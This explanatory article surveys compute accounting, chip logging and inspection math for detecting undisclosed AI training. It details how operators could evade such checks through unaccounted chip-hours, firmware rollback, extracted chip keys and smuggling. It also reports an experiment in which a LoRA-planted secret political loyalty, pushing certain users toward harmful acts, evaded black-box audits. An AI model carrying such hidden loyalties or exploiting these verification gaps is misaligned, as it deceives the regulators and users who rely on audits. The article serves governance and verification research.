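# Compute accounting and hardware logging for detecting undisclosed AI training

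## What is an undisclosed training run, and why look for it in the hardware?

An undisclosed training run is AI training that a developer has not reported, or has reported falsely, to whoever oversees it. Researchers in AI governance have proposed several ways to detect such runs through the hardware. An overseer could account for the working hours of every AI chip, have the chips keep records of what they do, or measure them from outside. AI chips are data-center processors, such as NVIDIA's H100, that companies use to train and run large AI models. Each proposal involves an operator, the company or state body that runs the chips, and an inspector, the regulator, foreign government or auditor who checks on it. Technical papers usually call them the "prover" and the "verifier".

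Suppose a company publishes the principles its chatbot follows and promises a regulator that it will not change them. Some months later, it secretly trains the model a little further so that the chatbot favours one candidate in conversations about one election. The regulator wants to know whether the company has kept its promise, but the published document, the product's name and nearly all of the chatbot's answers are unchanged.

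Anthropic published one such document, a long "constitution" for its Claude models, in January 2026. It uses the constitution at several stages of training and treats it as the final authority on how it wants Claude to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganized version of the company's equivalent document in October 2026. Neither company promises to keep its document unchanged. Anthropic calls its text a "living document", and OpenAI revised its own in public. The regulator's problem begins when a company does promise to keep its document unchanged and then quietly breaks that promise.

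### Weights, and the ways to change them

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it answers a question. Developers produce the weights in stages. In pretraining, a program starts with random weights, has the model predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, and after each batch adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights further on a much smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose, such as teaching the model to answer politely or follow a company's principles.

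Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. The developer freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra numbers, arranged in thin matrices whose product the model adds to the original weights. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a person, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Inference is running a finished model to produce answers, without changing its weights.

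The company in the example could use fine-tuning, with or without LoRA, or reinforcement learning.

### What the model's answers can reveal

A model's answers sometimes reveal more about its training than the company intends. In late 2025 Richard Weiss, an outsider, got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long unpublished document about its values. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* that Amanda Askell of Anthropic soon confirmed the company had used the document in training. Weiss succeeded because the model had learned a text it could recite, but a model trained on examples of slanted conversations may have no such text to repeat.

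*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports an experiment close to the opening case. Lamerton and Roger used LoRA to fine-tune three sizes of an open model, Qwen-2.5-Instruct, to encourage users with certain extreme views to take harmful actions in favor of one politician, and otherwise to act as a normal assistant. The behavior appeared in about 70% of the test conversations that met the condition, in at most one in 40 of those that did not, and in at most one in 100 where the politician was somebody else. They then tried five ways of questioning the models, from asking outright to starting the model's answer with the first words of a confession. None of the five exposed the loyalty, even when the auditor knew what kind of user triggered it. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, success rates ranged from zero to 17% across the methods and models.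 The samples were small (30 answers for each combination of method and model) and the models were modest for 2026, so the exact rates deserve little weight. An AI monitor that read the training data did pick out the planted examples, though less precisely as their share of the data fell. But a regulator cannot read the training data of an undeclared run.

Statistical tests are better at detecting that something has changed. A model computes a probability for every possible next token, and some providers share the highest ones with customers. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models a single letter, "x", recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply, and compared the averages over time. On small open models, the method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA was harder to detect because it changes the weights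 much less, by a factor of about 3,000 after one step in the smallest model they tested. They then checked 189 commercial services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes.

They could not say what had changed, because new weights, new software and new chips can all shift the probabilities, and the providers they asked either did not reply or declined to give details. Behavior can also change without training. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which the version of xAI's Grok on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt, the standing instructions a provider places before every conversation. Only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned probabilities.

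If a provider returns only text, the inspector needs a reference copy of the model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, scored each answer by how surprising it would be coming from the claimed model, allowed for settings that vary among honest providers, and counted the answers that still looked out of place. In 13 of 16 trial settings, 200 requests costing less than 16 US cents gave the test at least a 69% chance of catching a provider that secretly answered a tenth of its requests with another model. In one of the other three settings, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform to users with ordinary settings, and the test never caught it at that rate of substitution, even with 400 requests. A light fine-tune would probably resemble the original more closely than an earlier release does. The test also requires the claimed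 model's weights, so a company that keeps them secret would have to hand them over.

According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), no software method available to users reliably catches a determined provider that swaps models, and hardware-backed checks offer the most robust protection. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add that tests of a public product miss whatever the operator runs privately, and that a dishonest operator might recognize a test and respond to it differently. If a model helps with something dangerous, an inspector cannot tell from its answer whether its safeguards never worked or somebody fine-tuned them away. A model can also depart from its published principles without any deceit, as Anthropic acknowledges of Claude. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* judges current techniques for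 reading a model's inner workings inadequate for proving anything reliably to another party.

### Why chips are a place to look

All of these kinds of training have to run on some processor, and at large scale they run on AI chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) identifies four features that distinguish computing power from the other ingredients of AI. Outsiders can detect it, suppliers can withhold it, anyone can measure it, and very few firms make the chips. Data, algorithms and finished models lack most of these features because anyone who has them can easily copy them. TSMC alone manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board.

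Two units measure the work. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. A chip-hour is one AI chip in use, or available for use, for one hour. For a language model a rule of thumb gives the first:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters is the number of weights in the model, and tokens is the amount of text it processes in training. The six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. Processing the token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many operations, or four more. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

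For models that use only part of their weights for each token, only the active weights count. The rule also undercounts the compute used in reinforcement learning, where the model must first generate the answers it trains on.

Meta reported about 31 million H100 chip-hours for that run, which is 80 days on 16,000 chips. An H100 can draw up to 700 watts, so the chips alone would need up to about 11 megawatts, before cooling. Chip-hours convert only roughly into amounts of arithmetic. Meta's figures imply that each chip averaged about a third of its peak speed, and an inspector must estimate that fraction to judge how much training could fit into a given number of chip-hours.

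Training and mass-deploying leading models costs billions of dollars, according to Baker and colleagues, and a project of that size is hard to hide. Training also leaves physical traces. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) distinguished training from inference and idling by measuring the current flowing into a chip.

There are two serious objections to relying on chips to detect training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) is an early and detailed proposal for monitoring training through hardware. Shavit concedes that training a harmful model looks the same from outside as training a beneficial one. Both need the same machines and differ at most in code and data, so an inspector must learn something about what is being computed, as well as how much. Shavit also notes that by 2023 manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands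 of AI chips, many without the security features his scheme requires. Runs small enough to fit on unmonitored chips would escape it.

### Three claims to test

An inspector may want to test any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

One claim to verify is that no large training run took place beyond the declared ones. The usual approach is compute accounting, which matches all the available chip-hours to verified work to show that too few remain for a forbidden run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives the example of a developer that wants to prove it has trained nothing above some FLOP threshold.

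Another question is whether a declared run was what the developer said it was. An operator might report a run's size truthfully and lie about its data. Baker and colleagues separate this question from the search for undeclared work, since an operator could pass either check while failing the other. Repeating the whole run would be the obvious test, but according to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), no independent party can currently recompute a trained model and compare hashes to detect tampering. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes and does not reveal its contents.

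Hashes are more useful for checking the remaining claim, that the model in use has not changed since the inspector last checked it. On the day of release, the company could deposit a hash of the weights with the regulator, who would learn nothing about the weights but could later test whether a file matched. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes a related technique, the cryptographic commitment, which hides what a company has committed to and makes it infeasible to substitute something else afterwards. The paper's example is an insurer that passes an audit of the model it uses to decide claims, and whose customers want to know that it still uses that model.

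A commitment identifies the model the auditor approved, but it doesn't establish that the approval was sound. Luck and colleagues built models that scored over 99% on the auditor's test data but under 30% on fresh data of the same kind. A company could also produce the approved file on request while its chips ran a newer one. The useful evidence for a regulator is therefore a hash of what the chips hold in memory while they process the public's requests.

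Most proposals address the first claim. Shavit's framework looks for large rule-breaking runs and excludes the fine-tuning of existing models. Baker and colleagues consider only uses of thousands of chips over several months. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concentrate on pretraining but acknowledge that international agreements may later have to cover inference or post-training. Recent work still has this emphasis. For example, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that looks for large runs in the electricity use of a whole facility.

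The opening case depends on the third claim. A secret fine-tune may use so few chip-hours that it falls within the margin of error of compute accounting designed to detect pretraining. But the regulator may not need to find the training run. The altered weights take effect only when the company loads them onto the chips that serve customers, so a reliable check of those chips would reveal the change even if the training happened somewhere the regulator never looked. The check would have to cover any LoRA adapters as well as the original weights.

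All of this assumes what Shavit, borrowing a term from cryptography, calls a "covert adversary", an operator that may gain from breaking the rules but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. A high enough chance of detection will deter such an operator even if cheating remains possible, so many of the proposals check only random samples of chips or of work. The assumption fails for a government willing to break an agreement openly and turn inspectors away, although Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

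## How does compute accounting work?

Compute accounting starts from computing capacity because inspectors cannot directly observe the absence of a training run. A known number of chips can do only a limited amount of work in a month, and inspectors determine how much of that work they can verify.

In Scher and Thiergart's approach, the inspector first locates the operator's AI chips and sets aside any site too small to support a large training run. For the other sites, the operator keeps a registry of what its chips did. The inspector checks the registry, for example by repeating part of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust, then subtracts the chip-hours used for verified work from the total available to get the unaccounted compute. If this is less than a run above the agreed limit would need, the operator cannot have carried out such a run on those chips.

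The subtraction goes wrong if the inspector starts from too few chips or accepts too much of the declared work. Baker and colleagues therefore have operators declare both their chip clusters and the work they do on them. The inspector then checks that the declared clusters do no large undeclared work and that no large undeclared clusters exist. A cheating operator will target the weaker check, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance that the weaker check succeeds. The operator could also split a violation across the two checks and keep each part below the limit. To guard against this, Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, such as setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit.

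Baker and colleagues point out that accounting for chips is less intrusive than accounting for electricity, which has many other uses. When rules apply to one job at a time, a developer may split its work to avoid regulation. Seferis and Fist call this "compute structuring" in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, and look for ways to detect it from what a cloud provider could realistically observe. Counting every chip-hour also deals with this problem, because many small unverified jobs leave the same gap in the ledger as one large job.

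In AI policy, "compute accounting" can also mean adding up the compute that went into a model so that a regulator can tell whether its developer has crossed a legal threshold. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) use the term this way in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* and argue that technical ambiguities in how the total is calculated create loopholes. These ambiguities also matter to an inspector checking a ledger, because declared runs must stay within the limit.

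### A month on 100,000 chips

Take an operator with 100,000 H100s and a ledger that covers 30 days. Together the chips have 72 million chip-hours. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training, and 30 days last about 2.6 million seconds, so the cluster's capacity is

100,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Suppose the operator declares one training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which took Meta about 31 million chip-hours, and spends most of the rest answering customers' requests. Suppose too that the inspector manages to verify nearly everything:

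| Entry | Chip-hours (millions) | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 72.0 | 100% |
| Declared training run | 31.0 | 43% |
| Inference for customers | 32.4 | 45% |
| Idle and spare chips | 5.0 | 7% |
| Unaccounted | 3.6 | 5% |

The remaining 5% of capacity equals 5,000 chips running for the month. At full speed, they could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is more than the 10²⁵ FLOP above which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and about an eighth of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in California's SB 53. Some researchers have proposed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for an international ban. To enforce that limit, the inspector would have to account for more than 99.6% of the cluster's capacity.

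Assuming full speed is pessimistic, but it is the cautious choice because the inspector does not know how efficient a hidden run would be. Meta's chips averaged about a third of their peak, and at that rate the unaccounted chip-hours would yield only about 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The peak also depends on the number format. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which developers also use in training, as on 16-bit numbers.

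An operator that left 5% unaccounted for every month would accumulate about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP over a year, above California's threshold, although no single month's total came near it. The ledger therefore has to cover a period as long as the longest run the inspector wants to rule out. It also has to combine the operator's sites, because developers can spread one run over several data centers. The ledger can also overstate the compute available for a hidden run. A large run needs many chips working in step, so unaccounted hours scattered over thousands of machines may be useless for one, but the inspector counts them unless the operator can show that they were scattered.

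The compute in the unaccounted entry would also be enough for about 18,000 secret fine-tunes like the one in the opening example. Fine-tuning a model with 405 billion weights on 100 million tokens takes about 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or roughly 200 chip-hours at the efficiency Meta achieved.

### Where the slack comes from

A remainder of 5% is harder to reach than the table suggests, because several of the entries above it are themselves uncertain.

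Idle chips are one source of uncertainty. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count three kinds: spares kept to replace failed chips, chips that are down, and new racks not yet in service. The idle entry in the ledger above is larger than the unaccounted one, so if the inspector accepted the operator's idle figure without checking it, the compute available for a hidden run would more than double.

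Most large operators also own several types of chip, so the inspector needs a common unit, usually the "H100-equivalent". Chips differ in operations per second, memory and the connections between devices, all of which the UN Scientific Advisory Board lists as measurable properties of computing hardware. NVIDIA's H20, designed for the Chinese market, does arithmetic at about 15% of an H100's speed but moves data in and out of memory about a fifth faster. It is a poor substitute for an H100 when arithmetic limits the speed of the work, but it may be better for generating text, which is often limited by memory speed. No single conversion rate is right for both jobs, and a rate that suits the declared work may understate what the chips could do on other work.

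Efficiency probably matters more than either. Chips in a training run spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and the inspector cannot easily tell how much of the waiting was necessary. Keeping the ledger in chip-hours makes this problem less visible but does not remove it. Suppose Meta's chips averaged 34% of peak and better engineering could have reached 40%. The same run would then have taken about 26 million chip-hours instead of 31 million, leaving almost 5 million for other work. That is more than the whole unaccounted entry, and it results from a difference of six percentage points in efficiency, which even specialists would find hard to estimate.

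Programs also repeat some operations on purpose, which further complicates the estimate. During training, a program stores intermediate results that it later uses to work out how to adjust the model's weights. These results can fill a chip's memory, so developers often discard some of them and recompute them when needed. Recomputing all of them adds about two operations per weight for each token to the usual six. On a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, that comes to about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which happens to match the unaccounted 5% in the ledger. Developers usually recompute only some of the results, so the true figure is often much smaller.

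If the inspector allows for repeats that never took place, the operator can use the compute allotted to those repeats for other work. But an inspector who allows for no repeats will accuse honest operators of hiding something. Even real repeats may be unnecessary, in which case the chips could have finished the declared task sooner and done something else.

Baker and colleagues outline options for accounting for duplicated operations, one of several practical questions they say earlier research had hardly examined. In their general method, an inspector uses the declared job and the cluster's specifications to estimate the best efficiency the chips could reach and the power they would draw. Large undeclared use would then leave one or more signs: the declared job would look slower than it had to be, the chips would use more power than the job required, or the detailed pattern of the physical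 readings would not match the job.

Repeated operations especially weaken the second sign, because power readings do not distinguish them from new ones. The inspector has to determine whether the job needed the repeats, and could do so by running a sample of it on similar chips with and without them. If the job fits in memory and runs faster without the repeats, the extra time needs another explanation. This requires estimating how efficiently a given cluster could do a given job, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

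Some declared work is also hard to verify. Baker and colleagues put non-AI work on AI chips in a separate category, since the inspector has to check claims about that work too. Scher and Thiergart say the final step, arguing that too few chip-hours remain, is "non-trivial" for most ways of classifying what chips do. They favor reducing the amount of work that needs checking. An inspector could limit the connections between groups of chips, for example so that 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the rest of the data center. A group like this could still answer customers, because text takes little bandwidth, but it could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. The inspector could then deduct all of its hours without seeing any code, although small runs inside the group would remain possible.

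### Ledgers that companies keep themselves

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* forecast, proposed a version of compute accounting meant to let an AI company prove that it was deliberately slowing the development of more capable AI, which the group calls "pacing". Its *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that the US government require companies to spend at least a set share of their compute, such as 70%, on inference for customers, and another share, such as 25%, on safety research with published code and results. Auditors with access like that of a privileged employee would check the shares. They would not have to decide which research really concerned safety, because a company that labeled other research as safety research would have to publish it, and its competitors could use it.

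Lifland (2026) gave the idea its present name in November, in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. A company would regularly report how it used its compute, and third-party auditors, ideally with government support, would verify the reports. They would have to confirm that the compute they could see was used as reported and that the company used no other compute. Baker and colleagues propose similar checks for states.

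Dean and Larsen worked out the details a week later. A company would keep a database with an entry for every job, giving the chip-hours used, the type of chip and the time window. For research jobs, the entry also names the job's owner, its code and datasets, the AI agent that launched it and any jobs it launched. For inference, whether for customers or the company's own staff, the entry records the account that made the request, the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. It also includes the transcript, unless the company has agreed not to keep one. Entries for models that monitor other jobs point to those jobs. In their mock-up, one row records 96,000 chip-hours on NVIDIA's GB200 chips, used by a named employee to run a training script on a named collection of web text.

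The company then converts everything to a common unit and uses AI classifiers and people to sort it into work that makes AI more capable and work that does not. Dean and Larsen put any work with some positive effect on capabilities into the first group, even if it also helps safety. They admit that they have no crisp definition and that many edge cases exist. In their example disclosure, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers, 2% to customer traffic that the company also trains on, 4% to classifiers that detect misuse, and 4% to other research, while 7% is idle. A company might publish these figures every two weeks, together with its conversion rates, an estimate of its error rate, any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from the "other research" group. It would pick those projects at random, with larger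 ones more likely to be chosen.

An outside auditor verifies the disclosure, but Dean and Larsen argue that the basic procedure would not hold up against a company with a strong reason to cheat. Their diagram marks seven attacks, five between the chips and the database and two between the database and the published figures. Some of the attacks that worry them most need no explicit deception. For example, a company can have capabilities work done on outside compute that its ledger does not cover, or it can classify capabilities work as something else. They also mention lying executives and conspiracies hidden from the leadership. To make false reports riskier, they want companies to disclose first through the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires and then, as soon as possible, through a channel with real liability, such as financial filings. They expect that a chief executive and board facing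 such liability would start checking the figures themselves.

Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even under significant adversarial pressure. This is an estimate for a proposed system, not a trial result. When they posted the same proposal on the AI Futures Project's blog, they wrote that they were "not very confident in any given detail" of it (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

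Whether a 6% error is acceptable depends on what the ledger is for. One proposed use is to cap capabilities work at 15% of compute. If the error is a share of all compute, a company that reported 15% might really be using 21%, still far below the 66% in the example, so the cap could slow a company down even with imperfect checks. With the same error, the ledger is much weaker evidence that no large training run took place, since 6% of the 100,000-chip cluster's capacity is about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP a month.

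The disclosures also rest on records written by the company's own logging software, not by the chips. An auditor who doubts an entry has to compare it with something the company does not control, such as measurements of the chips. If a job is missing from the log, the only trace may be a shortage of recorded chip-hours, and the company can explain a small shortage as idle time.

The published percentages would not help detect the company that secretly fine-tunes its chatbot before an election. Slanting a model's answers adds nothing to its abilities, so the company could truthfully report the job as "other research". In a cluster of 100,000 chips, that category would hold nearly 3 million chip-hours a month. If an auditor drew 30 projects from it in proportion to their compute, a job using 200 chip-hours would have about a 0.2% chance of being included. The full database would help much more,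 because if the company had logged the job, an auditor could find a row naming its owner, code and dataset.

### Finding and counting the chips

The ledger above takes the 100,000 chips as given. In practice someone has to count them and make sure that the operator does not keep others elsewhere.

Baker and colleagues propose that an inspector pick chips at random and confirm their location and owner at every stage from manufacture to destruction. This would reveal whether large numbers of chips had been diverted to an undeclared cluster. Buyers of small quantities could be exempt. A registry of chips and their owners would make these checks easier, though Baker and colleagues do not consider it strictly necessary.

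Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers. A hidden data center may be difficult to find, and as methods for training across several sites improve, a number of modest sites could do the work of a large one. The supply chain for AI chips is narrow and well suited to monitoring. They would establish where the chips are at some starting date, through declarations and inspections or by watching the factories, and then keep track of them. Inspectors could begin almost immediately by visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras to confirm that none leave, but this requires physical access. Exempting small sites would save effort but carries some risk, as Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of around 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large training run. Inspectors may therefore have to monitor fairly small sites if a government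 is determined to cheat.

Chips can also help confirm their own location. In a ping-based check, trusted servers at known locations send a signal to the chip and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 1,500 kilometers from the server. Delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. Scher and Thiergart consider this key the main weakness, because anyone who extracted it could answer for the chip from somewhere else. The method requires no site visit and may reveal only a chip's general location, but it needs new chips or an added processor, probably with better protection against tampering.

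Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared ways to check the location of AI chips to enforce US export controls. One of the researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, explained the findings to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The team assessed inspections in person, by mail and by video, inventory software, and geolocation through satellites, network connections or pings. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met the team's requirements of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not catch more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. Feldgoise sees serious limitations in pings and recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up leads. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require location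 checks for AI chips.

The same interview gives an idea of how many chips an inspector might miss. One estimate is that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, four and a half times as many as in the cluster in the ledger above. This estimate is very uncertain. Indictments and press investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum, and researchers use statistical models to estimate the rest. Feldgoise points out that the total depends heavily on whether half or nine-tenths of the smuggling has gone undetected. Chips often pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user, and smugglers can divert them at each sale.

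Location checks would help against this, but the researchers wanted only to generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. They regard stopping it entirely as impossible. An inspector doing compute accounting needs a complete count, because each hidden chip adds its full capacity to the compute the inspector cannot see, however careful the records for the declared chips are.

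The AI Futures Project is more optimistic about what two cooperating governments could do. In Plan A, a scenario it published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to monitor each other's AI chips. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports the group's estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Most chips are in data centers too large to hide. The governments would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC, then move the chips to licensed sites open to the other side's auditors. New chips would be easier to control because few companies make them.

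The estimate assumes that both governments want the agreement to work. It is hard to reconcile with the smuggling figures, because a manufacturer's records list the first buyer, and a smuggled chip has usually passed through several more. China might know where smuggled chips ended up, but the United States would need a way to confirm China's account.

Even a very small share of the world's chips can provide a lot of hidden computing power. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of one percent of the some 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. At the efficiency Meta achieved, those chips could repeat the training of Llama 3.1 405B more than ten times in a month. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage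 over rivals with far more computing power. It does not claim that those chips would be too few for a large training run. Such a project could therefore be acceptable under a treaty meant to keep either side from winning a race, but not under one that banned every run above 10²⁵ FLOP.

A fixed limit also becomes harder to verify as operators buy more chips. On 100,000 H100s, 10²⁵ FLOP is about 4% of a month's capacity. On a million, it is about 0.4%, so an inspector would have to account for more than 99.6% of the chip-hours to rule out a single run of that size. Baker and colleagues add that chips are getting faster and algorithms more efficient, and they doubt that any verification system could hold AI below a given amount of compute indefinitely. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced models while others prepare defenses against what those models can do.

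## What would a chip record, and how many chips must be inspected?

An inspector who relies on a ledger must account for nearly every chip-hour before ruling out a hidden run. If each chip kept a record of its own work, the inspector could examine a small random sample of chips and would detect the run by finding just one that had taken part. Shavit developed this idea in detail in 2023, and later proposals have reused parts of his design.

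In that design, each chip runs firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls a device) that occasionally records part of the chip's memory contents. The operator regularly reports these records, together with evidence of the training that produced them. The inspector then picks chips at random from a directory of all the chips the operator owns, examines them physically and compares their records with the report.

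### Weight snapshots

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory. According to Epoch AI's newsletter *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), the weights of the open model Kimi K2.6 take up about 500 gigabytes even in a compact format. Each chip in NVIDIA's GB200 racks has about 186 gigabytes of memory. Training programs therefore split the weights into pieces, or shards, and place one on each chip. Every training step updates the shards, so each chip always holds a current piece of the model.

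To take a weight snapshot, the firmware freezes the chip at a random moment, sends a copy of its shard to the server's main processor for the operator to store, and computes a hash of the shard. The hash can stay on the chip, in permanent memory that only the firmware can write to, which suits a data center with no outside connection. Alternatively, the chip can sign the hash with a secret key, send it to a server that the inspector trusts, and wait for an acknowledgement before resuming work. The inspector can later ask the operator for the shard and check it against the hash.

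Snapshots must be taken at random times because, if the schedule were fixed, the operator could put other numbers in memory before each one. The firmware therefore has a small chance of interrupting the chip at each clock tick.

An inspector who reads one chip sees one shard, and cannot tell from it what the rest of the model looks like or how many other shards there are. But an unrelated run would almost certainly never produce the same shard, because a shard contains millions or billions of weights. Even if each weight could take only two values, a million of them would have 2^1,000,000 possible combinations. The shard therefore works as a fingerprint of its run, and the operator must explain each snapshot with a training transcript, a record of the run's data, settings and intermediate weights that allows parts of the run to be repeated. Shavit requires a transcript even for small runs,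 because an inspector cannot tell from a shard how large the run was.

### Protecting the firmware

The logging fails if the operator can install firmware that takes no snapshots. Shavit would rely on chips that start only firmware digitally signed by the manufacturer, and manufacturers would sign only versions that take the snapshots. NVIDIA has used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards.

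Manufacturers may already have signed software versions that keep no records, and those signatures would remain valid. The chips therefore need rollback protection, which makes them refuse to return to an older version. An operator could also delay the update until just before an inspection. To prevent this, the chip would have to send an attestation, a signed statement about the software it is running, well before the inspection.

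Shavit does not expect these measures to stop a determined government. The operator has unlimited physical access to its chips, and hardware security specialists generally accept that such access is enough to defeat signature checks and attestation. He adds physical inspections because most such attacks damage the chip in ways that would be nearly impossible to hide from an inspector, especially if the manufacturer seals the chip in tamper-evident packaging. The inspector confirms the serial number, which also shows that the operator has not secretly sold the chip, then reads the stored hashes and looks for damage. Inspections can take place at the data center, or the operator can remove the storage drives and ship the server to a neutral site.

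An operator that disabled the records would thus leave a different kind of evidence. This argument is weaker if the manufacturer colludes with the operator, because the manufacturer could sign firmware that can switch off the records.

### How many chips to inspect

The inspector has to examine enough chips to make it likely that at least one took part in the run and holds a snapshot from it. Suppose the run takes H FLOP and lasts T days, and one chip can do *a* FLOP per day. The operator then needs at least H / (*a*T) chips. If it owns C chips, a chip picked at random has a probability of at least H / (*a*TC) of having taken part.

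Some of the chips that took part will hold no snapshot. If the firmware takes an average of f snapshots a day at random times, the probability that a chip takes none in Tₘ days is e^(−fTₘ), and the probability that it takes at least one is 1 − e^(−fTₘ). Multiplying the two probabilities gives q, the chance that a single inspection exposes the run:

q = H / (aTC) × (1 − e^(−fTₘ))

The chance that s inspections all miss it is (1 − q)^s. An inspector who wants to catch the run with probability p needs this to be no more than 1 − p, and solving for s gives Shavit's formula:

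s ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q) × Tₘ / T

Here Tₘ is the reporting period, the time between rounds of inspections. The factor Tₘ / T appears because a run that lasts several periods goes through several rounds, so fewer chips need inspecting in each round.

Shavit's examples include a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which he projects for a 280-billion-weight version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model. For an operator with 100,000 H100s, as in the ledger above, the values are:

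| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| H | Size of the run in FLOP | 9.9 × 10²⁴ |
| a | FLOP one chip can do in a day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ |
| T | Length of the run | 30 days |
| C | Chips the operator owns | 100,000 |
| f | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| Tₘ | Reporting period | 30 days |
| p | Chance of catching the run | 90% |
| s | Inspections per reporting period | about 62 |

The run takes about 115,000 chip-days, or 3,819 chips for 30 days, which is 3.8% of the operator's stock. If chips save a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of those chips hold at least one from the run. A single inspection has a 3.6% chance of exposing the run, and 62 inspections together have a 90% chance. Repeating this every month takes about 760 inspections a year. Shavit's figure is 771, which matches a common approximation for small detection probabilities. Either way, the inspector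 examines fewer than 1% of the chips in a year. To rule out the same run through compute accounting, the inspector would have to verify about 96% of the month's chip-hours.

Raising the chance of detection from 90% to 99% only doubles the number of inspections. The size of the run matters much more. For the same operator, Shavit's table gives about 3,000 inspections a year for a run the size of Google's PaLM (2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and 60 for a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The method is poorly suited to detecting the secret fine-tune in the opening example, because 200 chip-hours would leave an average of less than one snapshot on the entire cluster.

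The guarantee covers only runs that reach at least 2H. A snapshot from the first H FLOP does not prove a violation, because the operator could have stopped training before crossing the limit, and a run that ended just after crossing it would leave almost no incriminating snapshots. Shavit therefore considers a run that continues for at least another H FLOP, and the formula gives the chance of catching a snapshot from that second part. In the example, the 62 monthly inspections have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To get the same assurance for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the inspector would have to halve H, which raises the total to about 1,530 inspections a year and lowers the limit to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Shavit suggests that missing a smaller violation may not matter much, since a model's performance improves slowly as compute increases.

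He also assumes that the chips run at full speed, which makes the run harder to catch because it needs fewer chips. At the one-third efficiency of Meta's Llama run, the operator would need about 11,000 chips for the month, and the inspector would need about 20 inspections instead of 62.

An operator gains little by making the run longer. Over 90 days the operator would need only 1,273 chips, but those chips would go through three rounds of inspections, and the inspector would need to check about 63 chips a month. Shavit calculates that training for up to a hundred times longer reduces the chance of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for less time makes detection more likely, because the same number of snapshots is spread over more chips.

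### Inspecting the world's chips

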